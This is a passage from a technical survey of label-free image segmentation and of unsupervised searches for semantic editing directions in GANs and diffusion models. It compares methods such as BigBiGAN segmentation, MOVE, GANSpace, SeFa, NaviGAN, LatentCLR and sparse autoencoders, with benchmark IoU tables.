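Nobody labelled images for BigBiGAN, its encoder or the U-Net, but people chose the assumptions behind the filters. These are that the object fills less than half the frame, stands out in brightness after the shift, and comes in one or a few large pieces. They are reasonable guesses about photographs and resemble the rules in the hand-designed methods that BigBiGAN outperformed.

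In the Flowers dataset, a flower often fills most of the picture, so the size filter rejected most of the generated samples, and the researchers switched it off for this dataset. That decision required knowing what the images look like. Such knowledge isn't a label, but someone applying the method to an unfamiliar collection would also have to decide whether to use the filter, without a benchmark to confirm the choice.

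A stronger objection came from Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), who classed the method as weakly supervised in *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models* because a person had to pick the direction by hand. This is fair to the June 2020 version, which they cite, but the ICML version largely resolves it with an automatic rule for choosing the direction. The two colour maps divide the pixels into a lighter and a darker group, and the restoration loss is the same whichever group is the object, so a person still seems to have to decide to keep the lighter one.

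The method uses no labels, but it needs a little human judgement. A person has to pick one direction out of 120, which takes minutes and serves for every image afterwards, whereas pixel labelling takes effort for each photograph.

### Optimising the direction itself

Instead of choosing from a list of candidates, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues adjust a single direction v directly, using two losses. The first penalises differences in the output of a simple edge detector before and after the shift, which keeps objects from moving or changing shape. The second rewards making the centre of the picture brighter and its borders darker, or the reverse. This second loss relies on photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle, so the method replaces a person's choice with an assumption about composition.

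They run the optimisation twice, once for a direction that lightens the foreground and once for a direction that darkens it. A pixel belongs to the object if it is lighter in the first shifted image than in the second. For BigBiGAN, the two directions have a dot product of −0.44, an angle of about 116°, so they are far from opposite, although the researchers describe them as almost antiparallel. Using both directions raised the IoU on ECSSD from 0.663 to 0.713.

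With BigBiGAN and the same filters as Voynov and colleagues, the method scored 0.713 on ECSSD, 0.528 on DUTS and 0.509 on DUT-OMRON, all higher than theirs. It scored 0.664 on birds and 0.541 on flowers. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues report beating the older method on four of the five benchmarks, but for birds and flowers they compare only with the version that uses random codes. They win on three against the version adapted with the encoder, which scored 0.804 on flowers. Their comparison has a rationale, since their segmenter never uses images from the benchmarks, but it leaves out the older method's best results.

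They also applied one procedure with fixed settings to twelve GANs, which gives a direct comparison between a generator trained with labels and one trained without. These scores use only the direction that lightens the foreground:

| IoU | CUB birds | Flowers | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBiGAN (no labels) | 0.601 | 0.479 | 0.663 | 0.486 | 0.451 |
| BigGAN (class labels) | 0.367 | 0.318 | 0.424 | 0.303 | 0.316 |

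So a generator can separate objects from backgrounds without class labels. The comparison doesn't show that labels do harm, because the two generators also differ in other ways, and BigGAN's own background-removal direction might have done better than this one.

Across nine of the GANs, those that generated more realistic images tended to give more accurate segmenters, which agrees with the U²-Net test. No generator other than BigBiGAN exceeded 0.44 on ECSSD, and one scored 0.075 on DUT-OMRON, so Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues are generous in calling the results reasonable for all twelve. Much of the success of this line of work came from BigBiGAN, which was unusually suitable.

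### Moving objects without a generator

*MOVE* (Bielski and Favaro, 2022) overtook both without using an image generator. It starts from the observation that shifting a foreground object slightly can leave a picture realistic. Its segmenter predicts a mask for a real photograph. A second network fills in the background behind the object, and the program pastes the object back a short distance away. If the mask misses part of a dog, that part stays behind and the picture contains a duplicate. A discriminator learns to detect such flaws, and the segmenter learns to avoid them. Without the shift, the IoU in the paper's ablation fell from 0.819 to zero, because nothing penalised a bad mask.

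The method uses a discriminator, an idea from GANs, but its information about objects comes mostly from DINO, a network trained on unlabelled photographs to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. DINO describes each small patch of an image with a list of numbers, and patches of the same object tend to get similar lists.

MOVE scored 0.858 on birds, compared with 0.710 for BigBiGAN, and 0.830 on ECSSD, compared with 0.713 for the method of Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues. Bielski and Favaro don't report a score on flowers. Their 2019 layered GAN for the same task scored only 0.380 on birds, and one reason they give for not using a generative model in MOVE is that such models are hard to train. MOVE can merge several objects into one mask, and shifting an object gives no information when the background is uniform, such as a clear sky.

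### Label-free segmentation in 2025 and 2026

GAN generators have dropped out of the leading work on this problem. Recent methods build on DINO and its successors, or learn from video. The table compares IoU on the saliency benchmarks:

| | Year | ECSSD | DUTS | DUT-OMRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voynov and colleagues | 2020 | 0.684 | 0.511 | 0.464 |
| Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues | 2021 | 0.713 | 0.528 | 0.509 |
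| MOVE | 2022 | 0.830 | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| MOVE, with a second network trained on its masks | 2022 | 0.835 | 0.728 | 0.666 |
| UnionSeg, added to an earlier method | 2025 | 0.802 | 0.666 | 0.617 |
| DINOv3, calibrated | 2026 | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.553 |

Wu, Moemeni and Caleb-Solly introduced UnionSeg in *Ensemble Foreground Management for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (2025). In their method, each of an image's 784 patches votes for the regions that resemble it. They take the regions with fewer votes as foreground and train a fast network to reproduce the result. Their comparison includes BigBiGAN as an old baseline but omits MOVE, and none of the IoU scores they list matches those of MOVE with its second network. *Split-Fuse-Transport* (2025) also trains a saliency detector without annotations, but it uses other measures, so its results can't be compared directly with these scores.

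Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* that DINOv2 and DINOv3 are much worse than the original DINO at grouping patches into objects. Before calibration, the mid-sized DINOv3 scored 0.612 on ECSSD and 0.310 on DUT-OMRON, below BigBiGAN's scores from 2020. The cause is a small set of directions in the space of patch descriptions, along which the networks produce smooth patterns even when the input is pure noise. In this DINOv3 model, 2% of the directions hold 65% of the variation on real photographs, which obscures the differences between objects. The calibration scales these directions down without any training, and it gave the scores in the table. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to training the network to predict the content of hidden patches.

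Other researchers have moved from marking one main object to segmenting everything in a picture. The standard model for this task is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained on an enormous set of annotated masks. *UnSAMv2* (2025) learns to segment at any level of detail, from whole objects to small parts, without human annotations. Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing as Humans Do*, use motion instead, because things that move together usually belong together. They extracted 21 million masks of moving regions from about 10,000 hours of unlabelled video and trained a network to recognise such regions in still images. Its results were comparable to SAM's across seven benchmarks. This is probably the strongest label-free result so far, although it can't be compared with the saliency scores because the task is different.

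Labels can still enter such systems through their components, as they did through BigGAN in 2020. Jian and colleagues point out that UnSAM, the predecessor of *UnSAMv2*, refines its masks with a network trained on human labels. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frozen Hyperspherical Features Guide the Selection of Pseudo Masks?*, use DINOv2 to choose among masks that SAM proposes. This selection needs no labels, but SAM was trained with them, and the researchers used 1,085 annotated images to decide how to train the final segmenter. They disclose this and describe only the selection step as label-free.

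## How the search for directions developed from 2020 to 2026

Segmentation needs only one good direction, but a person editing images wants many. Within months of the February 2020 preprint, other groups published faster ways to find them. Researchers later searched for directions in the generator's weights and internal features, and then in diffusion models.

### The claim to be first

Yandex Research calls its 2020 work the first to search for image manipulations "in a fully unsupervised manner". Synced makes the same claim in *Unsupervised Approach for GAN Interpretability Through Semantic Direction Discovery*, a news article from the week the preprint came out. The article mostly summarises the paper and quotes no outside researcher about it, so it adds little independent support.

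In 2018, Ramesh and colleagues had already developed a method that needed no labels, but it uses the Jacobian to trace a new path for each latent code instead of finding a vector that can be reused across codes. Voynov and Babenko appear to have been the first to find such reusable vectors in an already trained GAN without labels or choosing an edit in advance.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *GANSpace* gave the credit to that paper instead, which came out in April 2020, two months after the Yandex preprint. Another reviewer had listed the Yandex paper as prior work that *GANSpace* should discuss. The first reviewer then chose not to consider such recent papers in the assessment, so the remark is weak evidence of priority.

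### Directions from the first layer

In *GANSpace*, presented at NeurIPS in 2020, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues replaced training with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they drew many random codes z, converted each into the intermediate code w, and computed the principal components of the w codes. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises the variance of v·w, the second does the same among vectors perpendicular to the first, and so on. BigGAN has no such intermediate code, and its z varies equally in every direction, so PCA on z would not single out any direction. For this model, they instead applied PCA to the activations, which are the numbers an internal layer outputs, and used linear regression to find the latent shift that corresponds to each component.

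They also apply many shifts to only some of the generator's layers. StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, so a shift applied only to the late layers can change colours without changing shapes.

SeFa, which Yujun Shen and Bolei Zhou posted in July 2020, doesn't even need samples. Khrulkov and colleagues give the idea in one formula. The first layer of a generator multiplies the code by a matrix A and adds a constant b. Shifting the code by εn changes the result from Az + b to Az + b + εAn, and the difference, εAn, is the same for every z. SeFa chooses the unit vectors that make this difference largest,

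n* = argmax ‖An‖², with ‖n‖ = 1,

which are the leading eigenvectors of AᵀA. This amounts to the Jacobian method applied to the first layer alone, where the Jacobian is A at every code. It ignores the rest of the generator, but in return the directions are fixed and reusable.

The two methods are closely related. If z is standard normal and the first layer is linear, the layer's output has covariance AAᵀ, so the regression in *GANSpace* gives the same vectors as SeFa. They differ more on StyleGAN, where *GANSpace* uses the spread of the w codes and SeFa uses the weights that act on them.

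Both methods are faster than the reconstructor method, have almost no settings, and rank the directions they find. But a direction ranks highly because it varies a lot or causes a large change early in the generator, whereas the reconstructor method requires a direction to have a recognisable effect on the finished picture.

One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that *GANSpace* needed principal components and suggested that plain coordinate axes, combined with layer-wise edits, might work as well. In the reviewer's experience, many axes of StyleGAN and BigGAN were interpretable. The authors' reply didn't compare the two approaches, and two of the other three reviewers came to share the concern, though both still favoured the paper.

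In the Yandex paper's ratings, people could interpret BigGAN's coordinate axes far more often than random directions, so the reviewer was right about that generator. The reconstructor method's directions did only slightly better than the axes, so the same question applies to that method. On the other three generators, the axes did no better than random directions. BigGAN's design may explain the difference. It splits the latent code into parts and feeds each part to a different layer, so moving along one axis is already a layer-wise edit. If so, limiting an edit to one layer may matter more than how the direction is chosen.

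### Searching the generator's weights

*Navigating the GAN Parameter Space for Semantic Image Editing* (Cherepkov, Voynov and Babenko, 2021) presented a method known as NaviGAN, which edits images by changing the generator's weights instead of the latent code. An edit turns G_θ(z) into G_{θ+tξ}(z), where θ stands for all the generator's weights, ξ is a direction in the space of weights and t is the size of the shift.

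StyleGAN2 has millions of weights, too many to search at once, so they work on one layer at a time. They tried three searches:

- The first reuses the reconstructor, which now sees pictures from the original and altered generators and guesses which ξ separates them. To keep the problem small, the program factors the layer's weights into U·diag(σ)·V, a singular value decomposition, and adjusts only the singular values σ.
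- The second looks for the weight changes that alter the picture most, as measured by LPIPS, a network that estimates how different two images look to people. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives of the average squared LPIPS distance.
- The third, a hybrid, runs the reconstructor search only among combinations of those eigenvectors.

The resulting edits include longer noses, wider-set eyes, larger or rotated car wheels, and thicker horses. Early layers control overall geometry, middle layers the shape of parts, and late layers colour. One late-layer edit on horses removes the background.

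To compare the searches directly, the researchers used each one to produce 64 directions on the fourth layer of a generator of horse images, and labelled the effects by hand. The baseline changes one singular value at a time.

| Search | Effects found |
|---|---|
| Single singular values | thickness |
| Reconstructor | thickness, rotation, distance between legs |
| LPIPS eigenvectors | thickness, rotation, head size, body-to-head proportion, vertical shift |
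| Hybrid | thickness, rotation, distance between legs, body-to-head proportion, head rotation, belly size |

The hybrid search did best, but it produced only six named effects from 64 directions. Cherepkov and colleagues recommend using all three searches, since each can find effects that the others miss. On the "wheel size" edit, all three harmed image quality less than the baseline did, and none was clearly better than the other two. Shrinking the wheels damaged the images much faster than enlarging the wheels did, probably because the training photographs include cars with big wheels but none without wheels.

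They also tested whether a latent shift could produce the same edits. For a given ξ, they searched for the single vector h that minimises

E[ ‖G_θ(z + h) − G_{θ+ξ}(z)‖² ],

and repeated the search in the space of w codes and in the activations just before the altered layer. None of the results reproduced the wheel edit properly. This is fair evidence that no fixed latent direction has the same effect, although a different shift for each image might still work. The two spaces also overlap, since an "opened eyes" edit turned up both in the weights and among the latent directions from *GANSpace*.

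Editing weights has the advantage of not requiring a latent code. This let the researchers find directions in pix2pixHD, which turns labelled maps of street scenes into pictures and has no latent space.

### From editing controls to representations

Khrulkov and colleagues, also at Yandex, used directions to describe images instead of editing them. They trained an ordinary StyleGAN2, found k perpendicular directions with one of the unsupervised searches, and made these the columns of a matrix N. If an image is generated from the latent code w, the product wN describes it with k numbers, one for each direction. They then trained an encoder on 500,000 generated images to predict wN from the picture, so that it could also describe real images.

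They added a search of their own, DeepSpectral, which takes the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian of a deeper layer at one fixed code. This returns to the idea of Ramesh and colleagues, but reuses the vectors from that code everywhere. The table gives the mutual information gap, which is at most 1, for ten directions:

| | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
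| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |
| Reconstructor | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |

On Isaac3D, SeFa beat both sizes of InfoStyleGAN (0.328 and 0.404), a generator built for disentanglement. Khrulkov and colleagues infer that StyleGAN's latent space may already be highly disentangled. That seems too strong, given that the best score is 0.448 and most are below 0.2, but the comparison shows that an ordinary generator can compete with one built for disentanglement. The result doesn't favour the reconstructor method, though the test put that method at a disadvantage.

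The representations were also useful for other tasks. A network that used them to complete patterns of shapes in visual puzzles mostly exceeded 95% accuracy with SeFa's directions.

### A contrastive loss in place of the reconstructor

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, kept the principle that directions should be easy to tell apart but dropped the reconstructor. They compare changes inside the generator. For image i and direction k, the program runs the original and shifted codes up to a chosen layer and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which gives a feature difference f_ik. Training minimises

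ℓ(i, k) = −log [ Σ_{j≠i} exp(s(f_ik, f_jk)/τ) / Σ_j Σ_{l≠k} exp(s(f_ik, f_jl)/τ) ],

where s is the cosine similarity and τ a constant. The numerator grows when direction k causes similar changes in different images. The denominator grows when other directions cause similar changes to those of k, which the loss penalises. This is a contrastive loss, a type of loss that pulls matching examples together and pushes the others apart.

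A direction also no longer has to be a fixed vector. In the most flexible version, a small network computes the shift from the latent code, so the shift can differ from face to face. This version found three distinct kinds of smile. Fixed vectors were enough for common BigGAN edits such as zoom, rotation and background removal.

Training on BigGAN took about 20 minutes on two graphics cards. Yüksel and colleagues trained on a single class, a songbird called the bulbul, and then tried the directions on other classes. The background direction also worked on a teapot. A direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

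One hundred people judged whether the changes produced by 32 directions were semantically meaningful. On average, they answered "yes" for 14.4 directions, "maybe" for 10.0 and "no" for 6.2. The paper reports that 82% of the directions were meaningful and 80.59% showed an obvious change. Those percentages count every direction that didn't get a "no", and they appear to be swapped, because 6.2 "no" answers out of 32 leave about 80.6%. Counting only "yes" answers, participants found 45% of the directions meaningful.

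The comparisons with other methods are also limited. In Yüksel and colleagues' tests with smile predictors, their direction and *GANSpace*'s both raised the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.99, while SeFa's raised it to 0.89. But the methods' step sizes aren't equivalent, and the tests don't include the reconstructor method, so they can't show whether the contrastive loss improves on it.

### Chest scans

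Schön, Selvan and Petersen extended the 2020 method to medical images in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*. They trained a GAN and a variational autoencoder, both with latent codes of 32 numbers, on 246,016 slices from the chest scans of 1,010 patients. They searched each model for 32 directions and then for 100.

Eight kinds of direction appeared in both models: width, height, size, rotation, vertical position, thickness, breast size, and position along the body. The models were trained only on separate flat slices, but moving along the last direction took the image through neighbouring slices, so they had learned something about the body's three-dimensional structure.

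Their results also add to the doubts about reconstructor accuracy. With 100 directions, a small, older reconstructor produced more interpretable directions than a modern one, although the modern one classified directions more accurately. Forcing the directions to be perpendicular made them more entangled.

None of the eight directions concerns disease, although many of the scans came from lung cancer screening. The search may have missed such directions, or the first author, who labelled the directions without training in reading medical images, may not have recognised them. The method doesn't need labelled data, but in a specialised field it still needs an expert to interpret the directions it finds.

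### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Directions are harder to find in these models because the starting noise, the prompt and the internal state at every step all affect the image. Zhang and colleagues applied the reconstructor directly to diffusion models in 2023. More recent work on the same problem mostly uses other methods.

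Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition*, decompose the noisy image itself, factoring each channel of the latent code as a matrix and changing its singular values. In a model of faces, slightly lowering the largest values at a noisy stage changed gender or age, while lowering them at a cleaner stage changed makeup or face shape. In a text-guided model, they found it hard to predict which vector controls which attribute, so their editing method starts from two prompts, such as a photo of a man and a photo of a young man, and blends singular vectors from the two codes. Nobody has to interpret the vectors by hand, but the user has to choose the attribute first.

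Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, also use prompts to name directions. They record the activations in the middle layer of the denoising network, known as H-space, and subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another. Adding "a portrait of a woman" minus "a portrait of a man" to a picture of a king changes the king's gender. They also use distances in H-space to study bias. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the neutral prompt for a pilot lay closer to the male version, and fewer than 2% of the generated pilots looked female. For teachers, the two distances were nearly equal, and 58% looked female. The distances did not match the percentages perfectly across professions. Doctors lay slightly closer to the male version than lawyers did, but 45% of doctors looked female, compared with 25% of lawyers.

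According to Zeng and colleagues, several label-free searches in diffusion models still require a person to interpret each direction, which limits how many directions researchers can study. Prompts remove this work, but researchers then find only what they thought to ask for, which was Voynov and Babenko's complaint about supervised methods. Zeng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by clustering the activations for 24,700 captions of food photographs. One cluster contained square plates and another rectangular ones, a distinction nobody had asked about. The approach still depends on what captions describe.

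Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, come closer to an open-ended search. They generate many images from one prompt, such as "a picture of a cat", and pick two at a time. The program adds noise to the first image, has the model predict a clean version, and measures the squared difference between this prediction f and the second image z. It then computes how the numbers representing the word "cat" affect the difference:

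g = 2Jᵀ(f − z),

where J is the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to those numbers. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards any difference between the images that the word can't control. After collecting 10,000 of these gradients, they extract directions with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few learned directions at a time.

Across five concepts, the directions changed images about three times as much as random shifts of equal length. They also restored variety to a faster model that tended to produce repetitive images. The Fréchet distance between that model's images and those of the slower original fell from 38.8 to 19.9 for cats but hardly changed for monsters. But Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some directions have no clear interpretation.

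The Yandex work directly influenced only some of these methods. *LatentCLR* and the chest-scan study adopted its principle or its whole procedure. *SCALEX* cites NaviGAN only in a list of earlier work on GANs, and *ELROND* cites none of the Yandex papers. These two methods resemble the Yandex work because they address the same problem.

### Sparse autoencoders and the linear representation hypothesis

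Researchers who study other neural networks also look for meaningful directions, usually in activations. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey that presents interpretability as a tool for safer AI, calls these directions concept vectors. Most of the methods Räuker and colleagues describe start with examples of a concept and then find its direction. They warn that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, and that one direction can stand for unrelated concepts at different distances along it. They also argue that an interpretation is a hypothesis until it yields testable predictions, a standard that naming a direction from a row of pictures doesn't meet.

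Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe the linear representation hypothesis, which underlies much of this work. It holds that a network's activations x can be written as x = Dz, where the columns of D are concept directions and z gives the strength of each concept (here z is not a GAN's random input). The hypothesis also holds that there are far more directions than dimensions, that the directions are nearly perpendicular, and that only a few are active at once. Sparse autoencoders are trained to recover D and z from activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses a similar definition and notes that a trained encoder is fast but may give a worse z than solving for each input separately.

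As evidence for the hypothesis, Costa and colleagues cite studies of how vision models represent facial characteristics, geometry and lighting. The studies of geometry and lighting include work on GANs. Directions in a GAN's latent space support only part of the hypothesis. They show that a fixed vector can change one concept across many images, but not that only a few concepts are active at once. A generated face always has an age, a pose and a hair colour at the same time.

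Costa and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is incomplete even for activations. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, occupy several dimensions, and others form hierarchies or can't be read out with a linear operation. They tested how sparse autoencoders handle hierarchies, using artificial data with 20 concepts, nine of which were children of three parents. Two standard autoencoders merged the children's directions with their parents'. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings.

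Their alternative, MP-SAE, finds the direction that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what remains, so a general concept can come out first and a more specific one after it. MP-SAE recovered both levels when the concepts within a level overlapped little or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. On models that handle both images and text, it also found features that respond to a concept in either form, whereas standard autoencoders mostly learned separate features for images and text. Costa and colleagues don't offer it as a better general tool, because it assumes that concepts come in levels, and that assumption may suit flat or categorical concepts poorly.
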